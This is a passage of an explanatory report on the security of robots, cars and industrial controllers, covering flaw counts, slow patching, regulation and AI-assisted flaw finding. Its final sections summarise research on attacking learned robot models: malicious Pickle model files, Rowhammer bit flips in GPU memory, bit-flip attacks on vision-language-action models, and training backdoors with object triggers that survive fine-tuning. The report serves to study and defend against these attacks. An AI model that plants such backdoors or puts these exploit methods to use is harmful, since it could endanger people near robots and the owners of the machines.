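| Robot flaw that needs only network access, with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaw with a confirmed fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaw that could seriously affect physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Only 255 of the 1,134 records behind the best-known figure, 79.1%, are specific to robots. Most of the other 237 flaws presumably can be exploited only by an attacker who already has some access to the device or gets some help from a user. The last figure in the table is the group's judgement of what might happen, not a count of demonstrated attacks.

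For AI software, the share of flaws with a confirmed fix is 90%, compared with 49.8% for robots. Some of this gap is probably real, since firmware takes longer to fix, but some may come from record-keeping. Many AI programs are open source, so anyone can see in which version the developers fixed a flaw. A robot maker may fix a flaw on its own servers, as SharkNinja did, or release new firmware without saying what it contains. "No confirmed fix" therefore means that the compilers found no evidence of a fix, and the robot may no longer be vulnerable.

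Industrial controllers have the same problem on a larger scale. Many manufacturers build a program called CODESYS into their controllers to run the control logic. In late November 2026 its developer disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-127148, that lets anyone who can reach a controller's programming interface over the network run code on it without a password. The flaw affects 26 products. On 3 December, The Hacker News' *Critical CODESYS Flaw Lets Hackers Take Over Industrial Controllers Without a Password* (2026) listed fixes for 13 of them, with the other 13 due that month.

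Half of the products have a fix, but the share of machines with one may differ, because each product is a software package that may run on a handful of controllers or on hundreds of thousands. The developer estimates that well over 10 million CODESYS-compatible controllers are in use, but nobody has published how many of them have the flaw. Where a manufacturer has built CODESYS into its own hardware, the owner also has to wait for that manufacturer's firmware update.

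Researchers at Limes Security found this flaw and about 40 others in CODESYS software. They ran their own code on three operating systems and on a Schneider Electric controller. On their laboratory devices, they could make the code survive restarts until someone rewrote the firmware. They warn that most plants cannot check what a controller is actually running, so installing the fix does not show whether an intruder got in beforehand. The US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attack that used the flaw.

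The 26 products include a safety runtime, CODESYS Safety SIL2. Nobody has shown whether the flaw could defeat a certified safety function in a working machine. If it could, an attacker would need only a network connection to the controller, not the engineers' computer or the key switch that Triton depended on.

The CODESYS version for the WAGO PFC200 is also on the list of products that still have no fix. The attacker at the smaller Polish plant searched its network for CODESYS services, among others, but he got in through a PFC200 with a default password, so a fix for this flaw would not have kept him out.

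The industrial security company Dragos, cited by Báo Mới, found that 26% of the industrial advisories published in 2025 came without a patch or any other remedy from the manufacturer. Danfoss, whose refrigeration controllers were involved in the October attacks, disclosed a new critical flaw on 20 November 2026 and postponed the fix to a later software version. In the meantime, it advised owners to keep the controllers off the public internet.

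### What the records leave out

The attack on the smaller Polish plant almost went unrecorded. Contractors were working on site that day, and the company assumed that one of them had made a mistake. It reported the shutdown to CERT Polska for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it already knew about the attacks elsewhere, and the investigation still took more than three months. When the operators reset the controllers to restart the turbine, they also erased the controllers' logs, which Siemens confirmed could not be recovered.

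If the same shutdown had happened on a quiet day in June, it would probably have been recorded as a contractor's error. Engineers made a similar mistake with Triton, blaming a mechanical fault when the Saudi plant first shut down in June 2017, two months before the malware was discovered.

Published incidents are therefore a biased sample of attacks. Large, simultaneous or spectacular attacks are more likely to become public, while a single robot that stops working is sent for repair. Malware that alters a machine slightly is even less likely to be recorded. Companies also have reasons not to disclose attacks unless the law requires it. People can also make the opposite error and suspect hackers, without evidence, of causing a failure like Porsche's.

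Loose definitions also make incidents hard to count. The security company VicOne announced before the DEF CON conference in 2026 that it had tracked more than 20 public "incidents and vulnerability disclosures" for AI-driven machines in 18 months. That phrase includes flaws that researchers reported to the maker, so the total is not a count of attacks. Sammy Azdoufal's accidental access to DJI vacuums is hard to classify because thousands of machines were open to a stranger, yet there was no malware and no attack. He told the company, and DJI later paid a researcher, apparently him, $30,000, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*.

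Flaw databases have a bias of their own, because researchers find flaws where they look. Suppose two makers each sell a robot with 100 flaws. One robot costs $2,000, and researchers spend 200 days on it. The other costs $100,000 and gets 10 days. If each day of work uncovers 1% of the flaws that remain, the expected numbers are

100 × (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) ≈ 87

100 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 10

The cheap robot then looks nine times worse than the expensive one, though they are equally flawed. A similar effect probably explains part of Unitree's long record of known flaws. It could also cause a company that invites researchers and publishes its flaws to look worse than a competitor that threatens researchers with legal action.

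VicOne, which helped build the new robot database, also has a commercial interest in the counts because it sells security for cars and robots. According to CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions, the researchers behind VicOne's robot laboratory organise the hacking group's event. These interests don't make the records wrong, and anyone can check them because the database is open. But the choice of which figures to put first, and the judgement that 81 flaws could be physically dangerous, deserve more caution than a plain count.

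### Has malware disabled a learned controller?

There is no publicly confirmed case of malware disabling or altering the learned model that controls a vehicle or robot in normal use. The controllers in Poland, France, Saudi Arabia and Iran followed rules that people had written. The Delta attack stopped alarms and perhaps engines, but not a driving system.

The nearest case with a household robot is from May 2024, when strangers took over several Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in American homes. They steered the machines, watched through the cameras and shouted insults through the speakers. The vacuum uses a camera and AI to recognise obstacles, but as far as anyone has established, the intruders used the normal remote-control functions and did not change the software. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters repeatedly immobilised driverless taxis without hacking them, by putting a traffic cone on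 the bonnet.

How much the lack of a confirmed case proves depends on how many attacks would go unnoticed. Suppose that each attack on a learned controller has a chance d of being recognised and made public, independently of the others. After n attacks, the chance that the public has heard of none is

(1 − d)ⁿ

With d = 0.2, five attacks would all stay hidden about a third of the time, but twenty would do so only about 1% of the time. The value of d is a guess, and attacks by one careful group would not be independent. Still, the lack of known attacks makes it unlikely that such attacks are common, though a few could have happened.

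The small number of known attacks on vehicles and robots is only weak evidence that such attacks are difficult. The attack in Poland required only default passwords and a firmware file that nobody checked, and Unitree's robots have had equally basic gaps. Attacks may have been rare so far largely because few people had a reason to target these machines, and a power grid or a supermarket chain was more rewarding.

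## How protection differs from that of ordinary computers

A $400 phone normally won't run an operating system that its maker hasn't signed. Unitree's robots, which cost far more, still appeared to accept altered updates in February 2026. Carelessness is part of the reason, but some protections that work well on phones and PCs are also hard to use on a machine that has to keep moving safely.

The table shows what is typical in 2026. For PCs, servers and industrial controllers, it mostly follows NIST's point-by-point comparison of office computers with operational technology. Robots vary most, so their column often gives a range.

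| Measure | PCs and servers | Phones | Cars | Industrial controllers | Commercial robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First priority | Secret and correct data | Secret personal data | Safe driving | Safe operation without interruption | Safe movement, and privacy in homes |
| Boot checks | Common, but the owner can often switch them off | Nearly universal | Common on new main computers, patchy on small ECUs | On newer models, sometimes switched off | From full secure boot to none |
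| Who may install software | The owner or employer | The owner, mostly from an app store | The maker and its workshops | The plant's engineers | The maker, and often the owner |
| Malware detection or fixed lists | Detection | App review and signed apps | A fixed set of programs, little detection | Fixed lists possible, little detection | Often neither |
| Isolation | User accounts, virtual machines | A separate compartment for each app | Gateways and separate ECUs | Separate networks and safety controllers | From a safety controller to one computer for everything |
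| Network authentication | Passwords with a second factor, certificates | Certificates and keys unique to each phone | Good towards the maker's servers, partial on internal wiring | Often weak or default passwords | From unique keys to one shared password |
| Patch speed | Days to weeks | Days to weeks | Weeks by radio, months through workshops | Months to years | Days to never |
| Support life | About 5 to 10 years | Up to 7 years | Varies, for cars that run 15 years or more | Often shorter than the 10 to 20 years of service | Often not stated |
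| Response to a detected attack | Disconnect or shut down | Lock or erase | Warn the driver, keep steering and brakes working | Keep running, or shut down in a set order | Stop, if the robot can do so safely |
| Recovery | Reinstall from a backup | Reset by the owner | Workshop visit or new ECU | Reload the program or replace the device | Reset, or return to the maker |

### Deadlines and spare memory

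Antivirus software on a PC checks files as programs open them, and users don't mind a delay of a tenth of a second. A motor controller may have to finish a calculation every millisecond. If the calculation takes 0.7 ms and a security check occasionally adds 0.4 ms, the controller misses its deadline each time and the motor runs on an old command. Even if the checks are fast on average, a single late brake command can cause a crash, so designers run most checks before the machine starts moving or on another processor.

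Small controllers also have little memory to spare. Many Android phones store two copies of the operating system. An update goes into the unused copy, so if the update fails, the phone restarts from the old one. A controller with room for only one copy has to overwrite that copy, and a power cut halfway through can leave it unusable unless the bootloader can restart the update. More memory would solve this, but an extra dollar in each of 50 ECUs adds $50 million to the cost of a million cars.

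Older controllers may lack encryption, error logs and even passwords, and their owners often cannot add them. NIST notes that some suppliers forbid security programs from other companies. A plant that installs one anyway can lose its service contract.

### Why fixes arrive late

Suppose someone finds a flaw in the Linux network code that a robot arm uses. The Linux developers may fix it within days, but then the supplier of the arm's computer must adapt the fix, the arm's maker must test it on real arms, and the factory must find time to install it. Most of these steps are unnecessary on a PC because Microsoft sends the same update directly to hundreds of millions of machines.

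Testing takes longer too, since the maker has to show that the arm still stops within the same distance as before. If the repair affects a safety function, part of the certification may have to be repeated. NIST advises both the supplier and the plant to test each update thoroughly, and the plant often has to schedule the stoppage days or weeks ahead.

Cases like CrowdStrike's faulty file make this caution reasonable. Help Net Security's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports that Microsoft's October update left some PC users unable to switch a Windows security feature on or off, and that Microsoft fixed this with another update. A similar mistake in a brake controller could be dangerous rather than just annoying, as it is on a laptop.

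Restarting is also harder. A PC user can restart the computer at lunchtime and will notice if it doesn't come back on. An unstaffed substation has nobody on site to restart equipment, so a technician may have to drive out, and operators put off updates that carry this risk.

Long service lives make these problems worse. NIST puts the lifetime of office computers at three to five years and that of operational technology at 10 to 15, sometimes longer. If a carmaker chooses an operating system with ten years of support, spends three years developing the car and sells it for the next seven, the last buyers get a new car with an unsupported operating system, and may drive it for another 15 years.

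Software can also outlive the company behind it. Help Net Security describes an abandoned program from 2014 that was still checking for updates on 2.5 million Windows devices and 300,000 Macs. Anyone could have registered several of the internet addresses it contacted and sent malware to all of those devices, but someone noticed the problem in time. A robot whose maker goes bankrupt could be exposed to the same attack, although a proper signature check would protect it.

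### When an alarm goes off

A company that finds malware on a server can usually disconnect the server and restore a backup, losing a few hours of work. NIST describes short outages as tolerable for office systems but potentially unacceptable for systems that control physical equipment. A car that detects malware at 110 km/h has to keep steering, and a chemical plant may need hours to shut down without damage.

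False alarms also do more harm in a car than on an ordinary computer. Suppose a car's intrusion detector raises one false alarm in 10,000 hours of driving. A million cars that each drive 300 hours a year would then produce 30,000 false alarms a year. Few people would complain if each one blocked a file, but stopping a car on the road each time would probably cause more accidents than the attackers would. It therefore makes sense for such detectors to record and report attacks, and to leave the physical response to simpler systems such as an envelope monitor.

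The same conflict affects logins. An office computer can lock an account after several wrong passwords. On a control panel, a lockout could keep an operator from stopping a machine in an emergency, so NIST wants access controls that are strict but don't hinder the operator. One solution is an emergency stop that needs no password, as long as nobody can trigger it over the network.

Recovery depends on what the attacker damaged. After the Polish attacks, CISA warned that devices without firmware verification can suffer permanent damage, according to Manufacturing Business Technology. The agency told operators who can't add verification soon to plan for devices that no longer work. In practice, this means keeping spare controllers, whereas few people keep spare parts for their PCs.

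### Where embedded systems have the advantage

A PC has to run whatever programs its owner installs later, but a machine with a fixed purpose can be limited to a list of approved programs. For the G1's main computer, a list of the robot's own programs would need only a few dozen entries. Each entry could contain a program's hash, and the operating system would block anything else. This works against unknown malware, which antivirus software may miss, and it needs no daily updates.

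Traffic inside a fixed-purpose machine is also more regular. If a brake controller normally receives a certain message every 10 milliseconds, a second sender on the same wiring is easier to notice than an extra connection from a web browser. Neither method helps when the attacker takes over a permitted program in memory or uses it to send normal commands. Robots on which owners can install apps also lose some of the benefit.

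Machines can have physical limits that no software can change. A relief valve opens at a set pressure, a mechanical stop keeps an arm from swinging past a fixed point, and a small motor can produce only limited force. Office computers have no equivalent. Malware that can read a customer database can copy it within minutes, and nobody can get the copies back.

A well-designed industrial arm that runs only a fixed list of programs and has a separate safety controller and mechanical stops can be better protected against dangerous malware than any PC. Few owners get all three, and none of these protections stops malware from disabling the arm.

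### Phones are often ahead of robots

Apple and Google supply the operating systems for nearly all phones and can spread the cost of security over billions of devices, while a robot maker may sell only a few thousand. Criminals and spies have attacked phones for many years, and phone makers have responded. Each app on a phone runs in its own compartment, so a malicious game can't normally read the banking app's files. On the G1 EDU robot, by contrast, a flaw in the chatbot was enough to give an attacker access to the computer that controls the legs.

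In March 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published a test of a robot mower, a powered exoskeleton for walkers and a window-cleaning robot. The exoskeleton and the window cleaner did not check their updates for a valid signature, and they accepted Bluetooth connections from strangers. One set of login details gave access to 267 mowers. The researchers warned that someone nearby might be able to switch off the window cleaner's suction while it was on the glass.

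Three products are a small sample, and the researchers' company sells robot security. But phones have had the missing checks for more than a decade, and the checks don't conflict with real-time deadlines, because a robot can verify an update while parked at its charger.

### What the rules demand

Rules for these machines come from separate industries, and some are only guidance.

| Rule | Machines | Main demand | Force |
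|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-82 | Industrial, building and transport systems | Measures suited to physical processes | Guidance |
| IEC 62443 | Industrial automation | Separate zones, secure products and development | Voluntary unless a contract or law requires it |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Control of dangerous faults | Voluntary, but widely used |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Road vehicles | Control of cyber risks from design to scrapping | Voluntary, often used to meet UN rules |
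| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Mainly cars, vans, lorries and buses | Approved systems for cybersecurity and updates | Law in the EU and other countries that apply them |
| FDA duties | Connected medical devices sold in the US | Plans for flaws and updates, a list of software parts | Law |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Most other connected products sold in the EU | Secure design, updates and reporting | Law, in stages to December 2027 |

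Under IEC 62443, a plant's owner divides its network into zones and controls the links between them. The standard's four security levels range from protection against casual or accidental misuse to protection against attackers with large resources. An owner can require a high level for a safety controller and a lower one for an office printer.

Carmakers use two standards side by side because the risks from faults and attacks have to be estimated differently. If a fault could make a car suddenly brake hard by itself, engineers following ISO 26262 consider how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where such braking would be dangerous, and whether the driver could control it. For the most serious dangers, the target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours.

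Under ISO/SAE 21434, carmakers assess how feasible it would be for someone to cause the same braking deliberately. One of the standard's methods scores the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that an attacker needs. A resistor's failure rate may stay the same for 15 years, but an attack's score can become wrong as soon as someone publishes a tool that makes the attack easier. Carmakers therefore have to keep revising the score after the car is on the road.

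UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for selling cars. The maker has to show an approval authority that it manages cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, and then that each new model meets the requirements. Regulation 156 requires the maker to protect software updates from tampering and ensure that a failed update leaves the vehicle in a safe condition. In the EU, both have applied to all new cars since July 2024. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan there that year because its older electronics didn't meet the cybersecurity rules. Cars already on the road could stay in use.

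Since March 2023, US law has also required makers of new internet-capable medical devices to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale. They must provide regular updates, and faster ones for critical flaws. The law covers surgical robots and infusion pumps, but not a warehouse robot with the same computer inside.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and its dates

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is the broadest of these laws. It covers nearly every product with a direct or indirect data connection, but excludes products made exclusively for defence and those with their own EU rules, including cars, medical devices and certified aircraft.

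Makers will have to deliver products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, protect programs and commands from unauthorised changes, and fix flaws without delay. The Hitachi signature check that customers had to switch on would be hard to defend under these rules, as would a default password on every controller. The law allows different settings for a tailor-made product if the business buying it agrees.

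The law also addresses one cause of slow patching. Makers should separate security fixes from new features where technically feasible, and a fix that doesn't change the product's purpose normally doesn't count as a substantial modification. A maker can then repair a network flaw without repeating the whole cybersecurity assessment, though it may still have to repeat safety tests under other rules.

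Support must last as long as people can be expected to use the product, and at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. A robot arm that normally works for 15 years should therefore get more than five. But the maker sets the period and may take competitors' periods into account, which could keep support short across an industry.

NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns of an actively exploited flaw has 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours to send more detail. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timetable lists some supporting technical standards for 30 October 2027, only six weeks earlier.

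### Machines that fall between the rules

A robot sold in the EU before 11 December 2027 is generally exempt from the CRA's main requirements unless someone substantially modifies it later, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. The reporting duties still apply to it, even after its maker has ended support. But they concern flaws that a malicious attacker has exploited, so a flaw like UniBLEed, which a researcher demonstrated on his own robots, wouldn't by itself have to be reported.

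A machine's intended use can matter more than its design in determining which rules apply. Mondaq's *Exclusions and transitional scope under the EU Cyber Resilience Act* gives the example of a wellness tracker, which the Act covers, and a certified medical device, which it doesn't. An exoskeleton for walkers would come under the Act, while one for rehabilitation would come under the medical rules. If both were sold only in the US, the FDA duties would probably apply only to the medical one.

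In Europe, a driverless taxi needs vehicle approval but a pavement delivery robot generally doesn't, so the Cyber Resilience Act will cover the robot. The Act requires a stricter assessment for some listed products, such as baby monitors and smart door locks. Robots as such aren't listed, so the maker of a humanoid can usually assess the robot's cybersecurity itself under this law, though EU rules on machinery and AI may add other checks. None of the rules in the table requires a company that sells delivery or household robots only in the US to sign its updates.

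### AI tools that find flaws

The rules depend on makers keeping up with the flaws people find. In November 2026 Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in its monthly update, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). In October it had fixed 1,407. AI tools found many of them.

Embedded systems contain much of the same software as ordinary computers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a report on a joint effort to secure widely used programs, describes a flaw that its model Claude Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices. The flaw let an attacker forge certificates, the files that prove a server's identity, so a robot with the flawed version might have accepted an attacker's server as its maker's. The library's developers fixed the flaw, but the fix still has to reach each device.

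AI also helps researchers examine the finished machines. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used an AI tool in their test of the three consumer robots and found 38 flaws in about seven hours. Experts without the tool would have needed an estimated 33 hours. People guided the tool, and the times weren't controlled measurements. An outside team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours without the AI, so the tool may save less time than estimated. The paper's abstract also says finding the flaws would once have taken months, which doesn't fit the 33-hour estimate.

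Industrial controllers seem harder for AI to exploit. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*, reports a test by the security company Forescout in which AI succeeded against such controllers, but only with a lot of expert help and at a cost of over $500. A serious attacker could easily afford that, but would also need the experts, at least for now.

### Why slow devices suffer most

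When a maker publishes a fix, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find out what was wrong. ITPro's *Cybersecurity in the age of Mythos* describes AI tools that do this automatically and then work out an attack. Let n be the number of new flaws per year in a device's software, Tₚ the days until the device receives a fix, and Tₐ the days an attacker needs to turn that fix into an attack. If Tₚ is larger than Tₐ, the average number of flaws open to such attacks at any time is

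n · (Tₚ − Tₐ) / 365

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a phone gets fixes after 14 days and a robot arm after 200. If each has 10 flaws a year and attackers need 30 days to exploit one, then at any given time the phone has no unfixed flaws that attackers can exploit and the arm has about 5. If AI raises the number of flaws to 100 a year and cuts the attackers' time to 3 days, the phone has about 3 and the arm about 54. The arm has many more because each flaw stays unfixed for so long.

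In November 2026, CISA gave US federal agencies three days to fix a flaw that attackers were exploiting in certain builds of OpenSSH, the usual program for remote logins on Linux. Hackaday reports that the researcher who found the flaw advised checking systems made with Buildroot and Yocto, two common toolkits for embedded Linux. A factory that plans its stoppages weeks ahead can't update in three days, but it can block remote logins at the firewall in the meantime.

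Most flaws never lead to an attack. Of the roughly 95,000 that received an official number in 2026, only about 200 were on CISA's list of exploited flaws by mid-November. If robots share a password, another flaw found by AI doesn't make them much easier to attack.

### Can makers use the tools first?

A maker can search its source code for flaws before a product goes on sale, while an attacker often has only the finished firmware. ITPro, drawing on a briefing by the security company Sophos, sees this as an advantage for companies that keep their code private. Anthropic reports that business customers used one of its tools to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code. In the example above, removing 90 of the 100 flaws before sale would bring the arm back to about 5 open flaws, even with the faster attackers.

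This helps new machines most. For a robot already in a factory, finding the flaw was rarely the slowest step, and the maker still has to test the repair and get it installed. ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery* quotes a security manager who says that ordinary companies also don't install patches any faster just because suppliers produce more of them.

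Much of a robot's software is also open source, so attackers can search the same code, and volunteers often have to make the repairs. By May 2026, developers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings of all severities by November, with 217 marked as fixed. Some repairs go unannounced, as with robots, so the true number of fixes is probably higher. VulnCheck also found that many reports were duplicates, and that the developers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, didn't accept 19 of 34 published reports as security flaws.

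Some makers don't want security reports. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues contacted the exoskeleton's maker, it replied that it was not accepting security research from outsiders. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require companies selling new products in the EU to have a policy for handling such reports.

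## Attacks on the learned model

An attacker may still be able to compromise a robot through its learned model, even if its ordinary software has no unfixed flaws. If the weights of the delivery robot's model are never updated after release, an attacker can still hide ordinary malware in the file that holds them, change a few of them in memory, or tamper with the model's training before release. The attacker can also get the model to treat words as an order by showing them to the camera or speaking them into the microphone.

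A signature on the weights file stops only a few of these attacks, because it shows where the file came from but not what the model will do.

| Attack | Secure boot | Model signing | Envelope monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware in a model file | Only if the file isn't the one the maker signed | Only if someone swapped the file after publication | Limits movement, not spying |
| Changed weights in memory | No, but a restart restores them | No | Stops extreme movements only |
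| Backdoor from training | No | No, but it helps to trace affected robots | Only if the hidden behaviour breaks a limit |
| Words that act as commands | No, but it can remove changes made to system files | No | Only if the movement breaks a limit |

### Malware inside a model file

Many robot makers start from a model that someone else has published, often on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular collections of files created there between July 2025 and June 2026 and found that 929 (9.3%) contained models in a format called Pickle, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

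A Pickle file is a small program that Python, the usual programming language for AI, runs to rebuild the model. Its instructions can fetch a function by name and call it. Normally these functions reassemble the model's tables of weights. An attacker can instead name a function that passes commands to the operating system, and the commands run as soon as someone loads the model.

People do upload malicious models. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 145,000 models that had appeared on three sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026, running each one and recording its requests to the operating system. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of those they checked there. They describe two as real-world malware. One gave an attacker remote control of the computer and had been downloaded 108 times when they detected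 it, three days after it was uploaded. The other collected information about the computer and sent it out.

Four existing scanners, which inspect a file without running it, caught between 29% and 93% of the 41 models that Ali and Case's tool found. This comparison favours their tool because it includes only models that the tool caught. Their method also misses malware that stays inactive during the test. The older scanners also raise false alarms. In Qin and colleagues' tests, the one that Hugging Face uses flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. An engineer who sees that many false alarms will probably start to ignore them.

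A safer format can hold only data. A SafeTensors file, for example, contains the model's weights and a description of how they are arranged, but no instructions to run. The program that reads a model file can still have bugs. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes flaws in two other loading programs, Keras and Skops, that let a model file open a command line on the computer.

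It is hard to restrict what a Pickle file may do without also blocking harmless models. Qin and colleagues cite a loader that permits only functions on an approved list. It blocked 51 of 252 harmless models, including 36 of 51 from YOLO, a family of object detectors popular in robotics.

Pickle can also let malware into a robot without a model file. LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robot software, can run the model on a server and send the results to the robot. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), the server and robot exchanged Pickle data over a connection with no login or encryption, so anyone who could reach it could run code. The Hacker News (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Signing the model would not have prevented an attack, because the malicious data would arrive while the robot was working.

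### What a model signature proves

OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source software security, has a standard way to sign models, called OpenSSF Model Signing. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of its software in April 2025. The publisher's computer hashes every file in the model, including settings and weights. It lists these hashes in one document, the manifest, which the publisher signs (Red Hat, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*).

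The method works for any file format and model size. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue. OpenSSF notes that the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that deploys it, so other people handle the file before it is used.

Google (2025) describes the benefit of signing a model as knowing that it is "exactly the model that was created by the developers". If an intruder on a download server swaps the file, the signature check fails and the robot maker will notice. But if an attacker uploads an infected model under a plausible company name and signs it with his own key, the check succeeds, because the file does come from him. The maker still has to decide whether to trust that name.

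If the maker includes an infected model file in the robot's signed software, secure boot will accept it. Secure boot can undo the malware's changes to other system files at the next start, but the malware runs again whenever the robot loads the model. The maker therefore has to scan the model file or convert it to a data-only format before signing the software.

### Flipping bits in memory

A robot usually checks its weights when it loads them. They may then stay in memory for days, and an attacker who changes them there leaves the file and its hash untouched.

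One way to do so is Rowhammer. Memory chips store bits as electric charges arranged in rows. A program that accesses one row many thousands of times within a few hundredths of a second can make charge leak in neighbouring rows, until a 0 turns into a 1 or the reverse. The program can change these bits even if it doesn't have permission to write to those rows.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most large models. They used an NVIDIA A6000 workstation card with error correction switched off, and found eight bits they could flip in the part of its memory they tested.

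The damage depends on which bit flips. The attacked models stored each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for the digits. Take a weight of 0.05, which is 1.6 × 2⁻⁵. Flipping the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, and the weight becomes

1.6 × 2¹¹ ≈ 3,277

This one weight then affects the output more than thousands of others combined. In five image-recognition models, one such flip cut the average accuracy from 71.26% to 0.08%, while a flip among the digits left it at 71.24%. The researchers reported the worst result from 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour, but eight attempts were usually enough. They found no flips on the NVIDIA A100 or RTX 3080.

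Two attacks from 2026 went further. In one, *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used flipped bits to gain access to the card's whole memory. They then changed a single instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library, which cut accuracy from as much as 80% to 0%. The weights did not change, so even rehashing them in memory every second would not have detected the attack. The team also gained root access to the computer containing the card.

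NVIDIA's main advice against such attacks had been to switch on error correction, which repairs one flipped bit in each small block of memory and detects two. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four cards, compared with 16 in GPUHammer, and sometimes several flips fell in one block. This crashed an A6000 about once an hour even with error correction on. The paper also showed that attackers could still use the flips to gain higher privileges.

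In all three attacks, the attacker must already be able to run a program on the same graphics processor as the model. This is realistic for a robot whose model runs in a data centre where several customers share a card. It is less likely for a delivery robot with its own computer, which may also use a different type of memory. An attacker with root access to that computer doesn't need Rowhammer, because he can write to the memory directly.

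### Three wrong bits in a robot's model

Vision-language-action (VLA) models turn camera images and a request directly into movements. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how many bit flips would make one fail. They stored the weights as 8-bit integers, so no flip could change a weight by more than 128 steps. This prevents the explosive growth in the example above.

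The attacker therefore has to choose the bits carefully. For each bit, the researchers estimated its effect on the robot's movement as

effect ≈ g · Δw

where Δw is the change in the weight if that bit flips and g is how strongly the movement depends on the weight. They then flipped the bits with the largest effects. On one set of simulated tasks, three flips cut the success rate of OpenVLA, an openly available VLA model, from 88% to zero in 50 attempts. After 300 random flips it still succeeded 80% of the time. The three flips caused only a modest error in each movement, but the errors accumulated over about 200 steps.

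Another model, π₀, which refines random noise into a movement in ten stages, failed after about 100 bit flips. A later version, π₀.₅, controlled a real arm that had to put a block in a bowl. It succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts before the attack, in none of 20 after 100 chosen flips, and in 16 of 20 after 100 random ones. The researchers made these flips in software, so the results don't show whether an attacker could flip those particular bits with Rowhammer.

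An envelope monitor, which checks limits such as speed and reach, may not detect an attack on the model. In one test on recorded data, three bit flips reversed the gripper command in 99% of steps but hardly changed the arm's movement. A real arm would then let go of a cup it should hold, without exceeding any of those limits.

Gao and colleagues also tried protecting only the most sensitive weights. With 3.1% of OpenVLA's weights protected, the robot still succeeded in 60% of attempts after 100 bit flips, even though the attack targeted new bits to get around the protection. Protecting 14% of the part of π₀ that produces movements failed, so the maker would have to protect much more of that model.

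They also tried to create a backdoor by flipping bits, so that the robot would fail only when a chosen pattern was present, but it soon failed all the time. Three months later, *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) created a working backdoor with 68 flips. Sixty of them turned one of the model's internal channels into a detector for a red mug. The other eight, all in a single weight, amplified the detector's signal until it disrupted the robot's movements.

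In one simulated test, the task success rate was 0% with a red mug in view. It stayed above 94% with a green or blue mug but dropped to between 65% and 83% with an orange one, so a tester who used an orange mug might notice a problem. Across two models and four sets of tasks, success in ordinary scenes fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. All the experiments were simulated, and they assume an attacker who can flip any bit they choose.

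### Backdoors from training

Someone who influences a model's training can plant a backdoor without touching any robot. They add training examples that pair a certain object with the action they want. The model learns to take that action when the object is present, along with its other behavior.

Robot makers usually fine-tune a published model, which means training it further on their own examples, and this tends to erase simple backdoors. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a backdoor that survives fine-tuning. They found that the parts of a VLA model that process images and language change 100 to 1,000 times less during fine-tuning than the part that produces movements, so they planted the backdoor only in the stable parts. One of its triggers was a blue mug.

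After fine-tuning on clean examples, the model succeeded in 95.6% of one set of simulated tasks without the trigger and in 2.0% with it. A clean model scored 96.9% and 96.2%. The researchers combine the four numbers into an attack success rate:

(1 − 2.0/96.2) · (95.6/96.9) ≈ 96.6%

The attack's score has two factors. The first is the share of otherwise successful tasks that fail when the trigger is present, and the second lowers the score if the model also gets worse without the trigger. On three tabletop tasks with a real robot arm, the attack averaged 79.8%, compared with 36.6% for an older backdoor. The score doesn't reflect how dangerous a failure is, because an arm that freezes and one that hits somebody both count as failed tasks.

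Making a robot carry out a different task from start to finish is harder. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, report doing this with only 1% of the training examples poisoned. Their method also needs a special training procedure, so slipping a few bad examples into somebody else's data would probably not be enough.

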